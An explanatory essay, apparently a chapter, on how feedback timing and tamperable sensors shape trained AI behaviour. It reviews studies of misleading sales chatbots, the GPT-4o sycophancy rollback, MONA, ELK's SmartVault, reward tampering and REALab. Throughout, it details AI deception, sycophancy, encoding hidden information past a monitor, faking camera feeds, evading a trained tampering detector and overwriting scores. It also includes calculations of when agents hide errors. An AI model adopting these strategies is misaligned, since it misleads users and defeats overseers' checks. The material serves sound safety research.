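|---|---|---|
| Direct, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
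| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. If the chatbot had persuaded everyone not to buy, the average would have been 0. Hindsight training brought utility above zero but cut satisfaction by more than half, so a company that judged its chatbot by satisfaction alone would have kept the misleading chatbot. In the restaurant and course services, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

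The team then gave general truthfulness tests to chatbots trained only on shopping conversations. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether an answer contains invented facts, Llama-3-8B was right on 57% of question-answering items before the training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the averages were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.50 in the same order. Immediate feedback, which had trained the chatbot to mislead shoppers, also made it somewhat less reliable on these tests. The gains from hindsight feedback over the untrained model were mostly small, but they also appeared on privacy tests, where the model refused 71% of requests for personal data, up from 62%.

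For the main check, the researchers recruited 200 people online, gave each one a requirement and had them question a chatbot through a menu of prepared questions. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

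| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column matters most, because people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the point when RLHF normally collects ratings. Their immediate ratings correlated with the true utility of what they did only for the hindsight-trained chatbot. The study covered only ten scenarios, and the researchers assigned participants their shopping requirements.

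### What the simulated outcomes leave open

The television already lacked 8K resolution when the customer asked about it, and a rater with the chatbot's list would have caught the lie without waiting for the consequences. Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one Lang and colleagues analyzed on the grounds that the harm comes from what the user does after the conversation. The harm does come later, but the mistake behind the rating was about what the television could do at the time. The experiments don't test consequences that nobody could have looked up, such as whether a leaner supply chain will survive the next shortage.

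The outcomes were also easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model still gives the chatbot no incentive to lie, because what it tells the customer doesn't affect the model's errors. Their results support this, since PPO training still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes. But a chatbot can give bad advice even when training doesn't reward it for deceiving the customer. If a simulator consistently overlooks the risk that a cheap battery will catch fire, training will favor chatbots that recommend the battery, and those chatbots may do so without saying anything false.

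Raters with partial hindsight can still miss part of the outcome. In a failure the paper describes, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two qualified, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, learned that it had adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain because they never found out about the cheaper machine. Under the scoring rule, the purchase was worth 770/950, or about 0.81.

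The evidence that the simulated customer judges as people do is weaker than it sounds. In each of ten scenarios, a majority of 30 participants preferred the same store as the language model. Overall, the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But if the true rate of agreement on stores were 90%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about a third of the time. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and that people can value the same outcome differently.

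### Ratings of deployed assistants

ChatGPT users were the raters in a similar case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

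A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. Similar user judgments had helped to train the model and then to approve it, so the approval was unlikely to expose the flaw. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings and did not report what happened to users who acted on the model's encouragement.

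In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, or to make the user hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up more often than average. The models' classifications were usually within one severity level of a human judge's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

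Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, sometimes at once. One typical reaction was "It wasn't me." Signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in about 270 conversations, or 0.018% of those studied. Conversations with more potential for harm get better ratings on average, and some of them end in regret, but ratings were lower where users showed regret about an action. The researchers could detect regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation, so the study doesn't show that the same people first gave a thumbs-up and later changed their minds.

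In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them by cancelling subscriptions, confronting supposed conspirators or ending relationships. Most of these users went on believing, so regret was not the most common result. If asked a month later how satisfied they were, they might well give another good rating. Waiting doesn't turn a foresight rating into a hindsight rating unless somebody also shows the rater what the advice led to. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers may not solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that, on artificial prompts, such a model sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm.

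### Approving the plan instead of its result

A developer who distrusts immediate ratings can wait for the real outcome, simulate it, or have someone judge the plan in advance and train on that judgment alone. Waiting gives the rater the best evidence, but people suffer the harm in the meantime, and Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly for that reason. (Late consequences are different from the late reward signals, such as slow code checks and queued human reviews, for which Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, designed a fix: these reach the training process a few steps behind schedule, but the judgment would have been the same on time.)

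Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward it earns plus all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with the reward for that step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base the score on what the action actually led to.

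MONA targets multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that need at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It scores 1 for any set of correct tests, and up to 1 more for the share of tests that the program passes. Suppose, for illustration, that its programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.6 for thorough tests and 2.0 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, that step scores 1 either way, so the agent no longer gains by writing trivial tests to make the next step easier. If the overseer adds even 0.1 for tests that look useful, thorough tests score higher.

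The team ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. Under ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and earned high scores, but its programs failed a better set of hidden tests. MONA used the same step-by-step rewards and produced lower scores during training but better programs.

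In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with misgivings, and decided accordingly. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality. The monitor may have had less effect than it seems. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, the model still hid it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality.

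Their third test was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, but MONA's agent did not. Adding noise to the approval score made the agent less reliable at its task, but the researchers could still find a planning horizon that gave good performance without the hack.

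*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath 2026) tests what happens on that grid when a trained model supplies the approval. In the original team's released results, an ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while MONA's agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The best agent trained on learned approval also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and thinks it was undertrained. An agent that has learned to do very little won't have learned to cheat either, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. To build the approval score, Heath also trained a classifier to recognize cheating, but MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognize it.

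### Whose mistakes are worse

MONA would do little to help the customer who wanted an 8K television. The false claim takes a single step, and an overseer who judges it in advance is giving a foresight rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't cure sycophancy, and that the agent keeps an incentive to make the rater believe an action will turn out well.

The loan application shows the opposite weakness. A hindsight rater would see a series of excellent lending decisions and approve them, unaware that the agent had used nationality. In a variant of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the decision and used its result to score the rewritten application. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would pick up the nationality, and the reward hacking reappeared. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a concrete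 example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and name Liang and colleagues' method as an example of the approach they would avoid.

Liang and colleagues worry that raters will forecast outcomes badly, while Farquhar and colleagues worry about optimizing for outcomes that raters may misread. Which mistake is worse depends on the task. Rating in hindsight suits a television sale, because a salesman can easily distort the buyer's expectations, but it is easy to check afterward whether the set has 8K resolution. Approval in advance suits lending, where the results can look excellent even when the process broke a rule. In Go, the winner is always clear, but expert forecasts can be badly wrong. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would probably never have learned that move.

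They disagree more sharply about what happens as AI improves. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to become more reliable, since better models will predict outcomes more accurately. Farquhar and colleagues expect agents to find strategies that no person understands, so that a rater who sees the outcome still may not know how to judge it. More accurate prediction wouldn't solve that problem, because even a perfect simulator would have shown the lender the same excellent results.

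Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for an overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves. Next, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be without working out the rest of the plan, or hands the prediction to a research team or a prediction market. After that come simulated outcomes, first with the overseer carrying out the rest of the task and then with the AI doing so. The last is the real outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The hindsight method falls around the middle, because a simulated customer acts on the advice and a simulator shows the result. Moving toward outcomes should raise measured performance but make it harder to know why the agent performs well. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, because it reduces performance and people can still catch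 most hacks by monitoring.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Correcting a system late works only if people can tolerate the mistakes it makes before the correction. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from video clips, calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In that case, a late but accurate rating is good enough, because the system does some damage, gets a bad rating and improves.

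Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people a day, one piece of advice in a hundred is harmful, the harm takes 30 days to appear, and retraining takes another 10. By the time the corrected chatbot is ready, 400 people have had harmful advice. An apology may be enough if each of them has to return a television, but if they have lost their savings, the retraining comes too late for them, however accurate the ratings were. If a single decision can cause a disaster, the average outcome over many decisions means little.

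The same episode can be low-stakes for one party but not for another. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a user who had ended a relationship with the model's encouragement couldn't undo that by getting the old version back.

The condition also fails if the system can prevent people from correcting it. Farquhar and colleagues judged in January 2025 that people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They expected this to change as models grew more capable, especially if models could copy themselves, because an agent might then be too widely spread to fix or might resist. Christiano's condition therefore depends on people being able to retrain the system throughout the delay, as well as on the size of each mistake.

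Where the condition fails, somebody has to judge the action before it takes effect. Approval in advance works only if each step is small enough. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step safely smaller than any that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect, and they concede that this may severely constrain strongly superhuman systems. Simulation can show a rater an irreversible harm without anyone suffering it, if the simulator includes that harm. Developers can also forbid risky actions, for example by preventing an agent from permanently deleting files. To do so, they must know which actions are risky, which is easier in a data center than on the open internet.

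## When the agent can alter the sensors

A rater can trust the lines that remain in a log with the errors removed, but can't trust a record made by instruments the agent can alter. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a thought experiment to show how an agent might come to alter them without being asked to.

### The SmartVault

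The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and the building has so many locks, traps and other devices that no person knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does. Its predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. People grade these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their grades. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video this model grades highest.

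This design is attractive because people can grade a plan without understanding it. They only need to see whether the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end, even if the plan involves thousands of small adjustments to the building's machinery that nobody can follow.

The grade depends only on the predicted video, so two plans with the same predicted video get the same grade, even if one keeps the diamond and the other leaves a fake in its place. In an invented example, a burglar is on the way, the best defense stops him 95% of the time, and playing old footage into the camera feed works 99% of the time, so the plan that plays old footage gets the higher grade.

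| Plan | Diamond is safe | Video shows it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the vault | 95% | 95% |
| Play old footage and do nothing else | 0% | 99% |
| Defend the vault, and play old footage if that fails | 95% | 99.95% |

The search picks the plan in the last row. It protects the diamond as well as an honest defense does, but in the one case in twenty where the diamond is stolen, the owner still sees it on the screen and doesn't call the police. This is the same problem as the hidden installation error. If the system can't prepare both measures, the search picks the old footage alone, and the burglar steals the diamond. He may even do the tampering himself, since a plan that gives him time to leave a good replica also produces a good video.

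A weak system is less likely to tamper with the camera, because it searches only simple plans, and these either include no tampering or include only tampering that is obvious to the people grading the video. Plans without tampering look good only as often as the diamond is safe, but plans that fake the picture don't have this limit. So unless guarding the diamond is easier than faking its picture, a search that covers enough plans will find a fake that scores higher. Better prediction doesn't help, because the predictor is already right about what the camera will show. To predict this, it presumably has to represent the tampering somehow, and ARC's research program aims to get the model to report that information.

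### Altering the picture and altering the score

The SmartVault system grades every plan with its current grading model, so it gains nothing by planning to replace that model with a more generous one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this design "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. Under this design, the system still has an incentive to alter the camera's picture.

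Everitt and colleagues separate the two with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows that runs from one of the agent's actions, through the thing in question, to a reward. Simplified, the chains are:

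- *doing the task*: action → state of the world → observation → score
- *altering the picture*: action → sensor setting → observation → score
- *altering the score*: action → scoring rule → score

The sensor setting is whatever determines how the relevant facts appear in the observation. The scoring rule covers the program that computes the score, its output, and the feedback people use to update it. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived alters the observation. An agent that writes its own software update so that everything earns the maximum score alters the scoring rule. If a correct diagram lacks the chain for one of these changes, the agent has no incentive to make it. The presence of the chain shows only that the agent may have that incentive.

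Their examples are small grid games in which the agent earns points for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one game, the agent can step on tiles that switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. It earns the most by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. In another, stepping on a tile adds a fake diamond to what the camera shows. The agent earns the most by filling all four squares in the camera's view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

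When future outcomes are graded by the current rule, the agent can't raise its score by changing the rule, but it may not let people correct the rule either. In the game with switchable values, the rule starts out wrong and rewards rocks, and a person in the grid corrects it if the agent comes by. An agent that takes into account how a new rule would change its later behavior avoids the person and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current rule would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the person, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its rule, provided that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores states of the world, not the rule itself.

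An older idea for dealing with sensor tampering is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that remembers taping a photograph of a diamond to the lens still believes that there is no diamond behind it. But those beliefs are patterns of numbers in a network, and if the scoring rule interprets them incorrectly, the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the rule wrongly scores as success.

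An agent that sees through the same camera as the rater has some reason not to tamper with it. Covering the lens would blind the agent too, and it may need the view to do its work. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the agent has its own sensors.

### A sensor left out of the score

The vault's owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail against a system that can carry out sophisticated plans, and because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They count a person who visits the vault as another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

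A better version is to install a sensor and keep its readings out of the score. Faking a camera's picture can't raise the score if the camera doesn't count toward it, so the search won't choose a plan that fakes the picture if doing so takes any extra effort. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a toy world in which this would work. A diamond sits on a plate that reports weight, and two cameras report only the color of what is in front of them. If the score depends on the cameras alone, a robot that pushes diamond-colored rocks in front of them gets full marks while a thief takes the diamond, but the plate reads zero.

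The agent may infer that the plate exists, for example from the building's wiring or the owner's past behavior, but that alone doesn't make faking it worthwhile if its readings don't affect the score. They can affect the score indirectly if the people who grade videos have also seen them. The grades then depend on the readings, and a grading model may learn to work out what the plate would show and what a person would conclude from it. Faking the plate would then raise the score, even though nobody gave the system the readings. Keeping the readings from the graders removes this incentive, but a schemer would still fake the plate to avoid discovery.

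A single act may also fool every sensor at once. Putting a replica on the pedestal fools all the cameras, including one the agent has never detected. Adding cameras that count toward the score can make this more likely. If there is one camera, the easiest trick may be to tamper with its feed, which a hidden camera would expose, but if there are twenty, it may be easier to make one replica, which also fools the hidden camera. A held-out sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something quite different from the others, so that faking it takes separate work. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a 2022 contest announcement, describes an extreme case that entries had to handle, in which the system has disconnected the cameras and controls from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation, and no later experiment would reveal it. ARC chose its cases to break proposals and doesn't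 claim that they will all arise in practice.

A held-out sensor also loses value each time developers act on what it shows. Suppose a team thinks its method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound method produces an honest system 80% of the time, a dishonest one that the sensor catches 15% of the time, and a dishonest one that fools the sensor 5% of the time. For an unsound method, the figures are 5%, 80% and 15%. If the team's first system passes the check, the probability that it is honest is 81%. If three systems fail and the fourth passes, the probability that the fourth is honest is only 27%, because the failures show that the method is probably unsound. That probability is even lower if the team changed its design to remove the mismatch the sensor had revealed.

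### Rating an action the agent did not take

Held-out sensors expose tampering but don't stop training from rewarding it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove the reward for tampering. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the rater to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

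Suppose that working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but that tampering adds 10 points to whatever rating arrives at that step. Ordinary training rates the action the agent carried out, so working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the policy tampers. Whichever action the agent asks about, the extra points arrive with probability p, because they depend only on the action it carried out. The average recorded ratings are then

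working: 1 + 10p

tampering: 0 + 10p.

Working is ahead by 1 point whatever p is. Training responds to differences between ratings, so on average the extra points cancel out. Having a person approve each action before the agent carries it out would also protect training, since an action can't corrupt a rating that has already arrived. Decoupling gives the same protection but lets people give their ratings after the agent acts. It works even if the rater doesn't recognize tampering or sees nothing wrong with it. The agent may not learn to avoid tampering in that case, but it won't learn to seek it out for the false points.

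The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent might have asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings only when the agent asks about those same actions. If tampering adds its 10 points only when the agent asks about tampering, working earns an average of 1 and tampering earns 10p, so training favors tampering once p exceeds 0.1. A policy that starts with p below 0.1 is pushed toward working. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee holds in general when such actions are rare enough, but they didn't prove it.

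A tampered camera probably also breaks the assumption behind decoupled approval, because the distortion depends on which action the rater is asked about. A rater who watches old footage of a safe diamond will rate "keep watching" too high and "call the police" too low. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to tampering with the score than to tampering with what the rater sees. It also needs raters to accurately judge the long-term consequences of actions whose results nobody will see, so it is a foresight rating and carries the usual risk that the rater forecasts badly.

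### The experiments in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world that the same group had built for studying tampering and described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The world has no secure channel for feedback. It stores each score as the distance between a pair of blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a room with an apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

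| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Even without decoupling, approval removed most of the tampering. Those agents valued each action by its immediate rating, so they had no reason to go looking for the blocks, but they threw any they came across on the way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues warn that this partial protection fails in tasks where chances to tamper lie along the route to the goal. The approval figures in the table come from agents trained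 with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

The detector was a neural network trained on labeled recordings of tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. The researchers then made the detector part of the reward and ended any episode in which it fired. A new agent trained this way learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The detector became unreliable once an agent trained against it, which is the argument for leaving some sensors out of the score.

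These results date from 2020 and come from agents that collected apples in a simulated room. Each figure averages a few training runs, and training took roughly 100 million steps. The approval ratings came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards, not from people, so the experiments didn't test how hard it is to judge an action that nobody carries out. They also didn't test the SmartVault's problem, because the agents tampered with the stored score and not with a rater's view. The box-pushing grid on which Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in 2025 comes closer to that problem, because the agent could block a camera. But that experiment tested only the effect of crediting each step separately, and the agent had no second action to ask about.

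### Tampering in the formal model

In Lang and colleagues' model, what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. The model can cover an agent that alters the camera, because the camera is part of the world. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as O(S; θ), where S contains the facts relevant to the task and θ is the sensor setting. If the full state is the pair (S, θ), the observation is again a fixed function of the state, and a state with a tampered camera is one that looks like a better state. J_obs, the average value that the rater expects, can then be calculated as before, and the theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification still holds.

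The formal model doesn't require a definition of tampering, which is convenient because the term is hard to define. Everitt and colleagues point out that a camera with a photograph in front of it still accurately shows whatever is in front of it. The photograph counts as tampering only because someone has decided that the camera should show where the diamond is.

The model also shows that suspicion helps the vault's owner less than it helped the user with the installation log. Let a safe diamond be worth 1 and an openly stolen one 0, and let a theft behind a faked picture be worth −r. An owner who sees the diamond on the screen and gives probability q to a fake values that picture at

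(1 − q) − qr = 1 − q(1 + r).

An empty pedestal is worth 0 to the owner, so a plan's value is the probability that the screen shows the diamond, multiplied by 1 − q(1 + r). An honest defense and a fake produce the same picture, so suspicion lowers the value of both in proportion, and their order stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive. In the software example, enough suspicion made the agent log its errors, because an admitted failure could look better than silence that the rater finds suspicious. Here, if q exceeds 1/(1 + r), the multiplier becomes negative and the order reverses, so the best-looking plan is the one most likely to show an empty pedestal. With r = 1, an owner who thinks the picture is more likely fake than real rewards the system for letting the burglar take the diamond in view of the camera.

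An altered score needs an extra term, because Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's judgments reach the learning algorithm intact. If J_rec is the average score on file, then

J_rec − J = (J_rec − J_obs) + (J_obs − J).

The first bracket is the effect of altering the record. Locking the file makes this effect zero, and decoupled approval keeps training from optimizing for it if the distortion is the same for every question. The second bracket is the rater's own error, including every mistake that a false picture causes. Even a perfectly secure file does not reduce that error.

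Tampering that outlasts an episode fits less neatly into the analysis by Lang and colleagues, which assumes that each episode starts afresh and that the rater always interprets the same observations in the same way. A camera that still plays old footage after the agent has finished will also misrepresent the next episode, even if the agent behaves honestly in it. The ratings then no longer depend only on what happened in the episode being rated, and comparing episodes no longer recovers the value the rater would have put on each.

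## Predicting what each kind of agent will do

J_obs shows which behavior a set of ratings rewards. To predict what a trained agent will do, a developer also has to know which quantity the agent is trying to maximize and find the action that yields the most of it. The table below does this for the three pure types in five cases. It assumes each agent knows what tricks are available and how the rater interprets the evidence, and that the rater's honest judgment becomes the score. The reward agent wants the highest score for the current episode. The approval agent wants the rater to approve at the time of rating.

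| Case | Reward agent | Approval agent | Intended-value agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error the rater never sees | Hides it | Hides it | Logs it |
| Proof that costs more than it is worth | Proves the work to a distrustful rater, skips the work for a trusting one | Does the same | Does the work without the proof |
| Sensors the agent can alter | Fakes the picture, unless the score is easier to reach | Fakes the picture | Does the task and leaves the sensors alone |
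| A score the agent can alter | Overwrites it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Harm that appears after the rating | Ignores it | Ignores it | Avoids it |

### Reasoning out the cells

The unseen error is the failed CUDA installation from Example A in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The half-suspicious rater gives 4.5 for hiding errors and 3.5 for logging them, so the reward agent hides them for the score and the approval agent hides them to please the rater. The intended-value agent logs them because hiding them has a true value of only 3.0. It would have no reason to prefer logging if the user didn't mind not knowing about a failure.

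In Example B, the agent can prove to the rater that it installed NumPy by logging verbosely, but this lowers the true value. The intended-value agent installs quietly whatever the rater thinks, because that has the highest true value. The other two agents do whatever gets the highest rating, which is verbose logging with the distrustful rater and no installation with the trusting one. The prediction for the intended-value agent assumes that it keeps its goal. Low ratings for quiet work train the agent away from it, and an agent that understood this might log verbosely to avoid being changed, as in Cotra's argument about playing the training game.

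In the SmartVault, the reward and approval agents defend the vault and keep the old footage ready, because that plan gives the best-looking video. The intended-value agent defends the vault without the footage, because the footage does nothing to protect the diamond. With the earlier figures, the agents behave differently only in the one break-in out of twenty that succeeds. A developer who watched the other nineteen would see all three agents guard the vault equally well, unless they inspected the equipment and found the footage.

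If the reward agent can also write to the score file, it doesn't need to guard anything. The approval agent gains nothing from changing the file, because the rater judges from the screen. If the rater checks the file later, the approval agent does have a reason to change it, since the number then works like another sensor. It would write a number the rater could believe, while a reward agent would write the largest number the file accepts.

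"The score" can also mean either the number in the logs or the number that training uses to adjust the policy. Redwood Research describes an agent that cares about the second. If it found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if its work failed the tests and the logged score stayed low. A developer who checked only the logs would see a poor result and no sign of tampering. A related kind of agent, which wants to be deployed, would not overwrite the number if it expected developers to find out and decide against deploying it.

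Suppose the harm arrives late, and an assistant can repair a program in two ways. A quick patch is worth 6 points today but will destroy data worth 10 points next month, and a careful patch is worth 5 points and does no damage. A rater who doesn't foresee the damage gives 6 to the quick patch and 5 to the careful one, so the reward and approval agents choose the quick patch. The intended-value agent counts the later damage, compares −4 with 5, and chooses the careful patch. If the rater foresaw the damage, all three agents would choose the careful patch, but the assistant can influence what the rater expects, as the chatbots trained on immediate ratings did when they described televisions.

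### What a later discovery changes

The reward agent and the approval agent do the same thing in three of the five cases. In the sensor case, they differ only if the reward agent can access the score. Developers could tell the agents apart by making the score editable, but few will want to leave it unprotected. It is safer to vary the chance that the rater later finds out what happened.

The analysis in *When Your AIs Deceive You* ends with the rating. The calculations from here on extend its numbers to what happens afterward. They are illustrations and appear in none of the papers. Suppose a user later discovers a hidden CUDA failure with probability d. The installation succeeds half the time, which is worth 11 to the user. A hidden failure is worth −2 to the user if it stays hidden and −5 once they know about it. The user's final opinion of an agent that hides errors is therefore, on average,

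0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × [(1 − d)(−2) + d(−5)] = 4.5 − 1.5d.

Logging errors is worth 3.5 whatever the probability of discovery, d, because nothing remains to be discovered. For an approval agent that cares about the user's final opinion, hiding errors is worth 4.5 − 1.5d, so it hides them only if d is below 2/3. A reward agent whose score is already fixed ignores d and hides errors even if discovery is certain.

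The threshold can be found without going through the individual outcomes. If a check happens with probability d whatever the agent did, and always reveals the truth, the final opinion of a policy π averages

(1 − d) × J_obs(π) + d × J(π).

Now compare the policy that looks best with the one that is best. The approval agent switches to the better one when

d > gain in appearance / (gain in appearance + loss in reality).

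Here hiding gains 1.0 in appearance and loses 0.5 in reality, so the chance of discovery needed to deter it is 1.0/1.5, or 2/3 again. The quick patch gains 1 point in appearance and loses 9 in reality, so a 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. The more a deception harms the user relative to how much it improves the agent's appearance, the less checking is needed to deter it.

The chance of discovery can also make an agent stop when suspicion can't. When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, but no amount of suspicion makes the ratings favor stopping. With a half-suspicious rater, hiding looks 1.3 points better than stopping but is actually 4.4 points worse, so an approval agent that cares about the final opinion stops once d exceeds 1.3/5.7, or about 23%. Suspicion makes the rater value every silent log less, including an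 honest one, while a check clears the honest agent and exposes the one hiding a failure. If the user can discover only hidden failures, so that nobody clears the honest agent, the threshold rises to about 48%.

The NumPy example works the same way. The distrustful rater's approval agent drops the verbose log if the chance of a later check is above about 78%, and the trusting rater's agent starts doing the work if that chance is above about 58%. Both thresholds are high, but the user will probably eventually run a program that needs NumPy and find out whether it is installed.

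In the vault, if a faked picture is as bad for the owner as a safe diamond is good, even a 2% chance that the owner will visit makes an honest defense a better plan than only playing old footage. Keeping the footage as a backup is still worthwhile for the agent until the chance reaches 50%, because the agent uses it only after the diamond is gone. This assumes that the agent can't interfere with the visit.

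A user can suffer harm without learning where it came from, so d has to be the chance that the user both notices the harm and traces it to the agent. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them, which implies a low d even though the harm had already arrived. An approval agent also has a reason to lower d itself. If better concealment cuts the chance of discovery from 80% to 50%, the value of hiding rises from 3.3 to 3.75, and an agent that had been logging its errors goes back to hiding them.

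### Scores that developers can revise

The reward agent is indifferent to discovery only if the score is final. If developers correct the score whenever someone discovers a hidden failure, and the agent cares about the corrected score, then hiding is worth 4.5 − 1.5d to it too. It therefore stops hiding failures at the same threshold, d = 2/3. The table compares the agents in Example A under each assumption.

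| What the agent is after | Logging errors | Hiding errors | Hides errors if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score that is final | 3.5 | 4.5 | always |
| A score corrected after discovery | 3.5 | 4.5 − 1.5d | d is below 2/3 |
| Approval at the time of rating | 3.5 | 4.5 | always |
| Approval after discovery | 3.5 | 4.5 − 1.5d | d is below 2/3 |
| Approval on full information | 3.5 | 3.0 | never |
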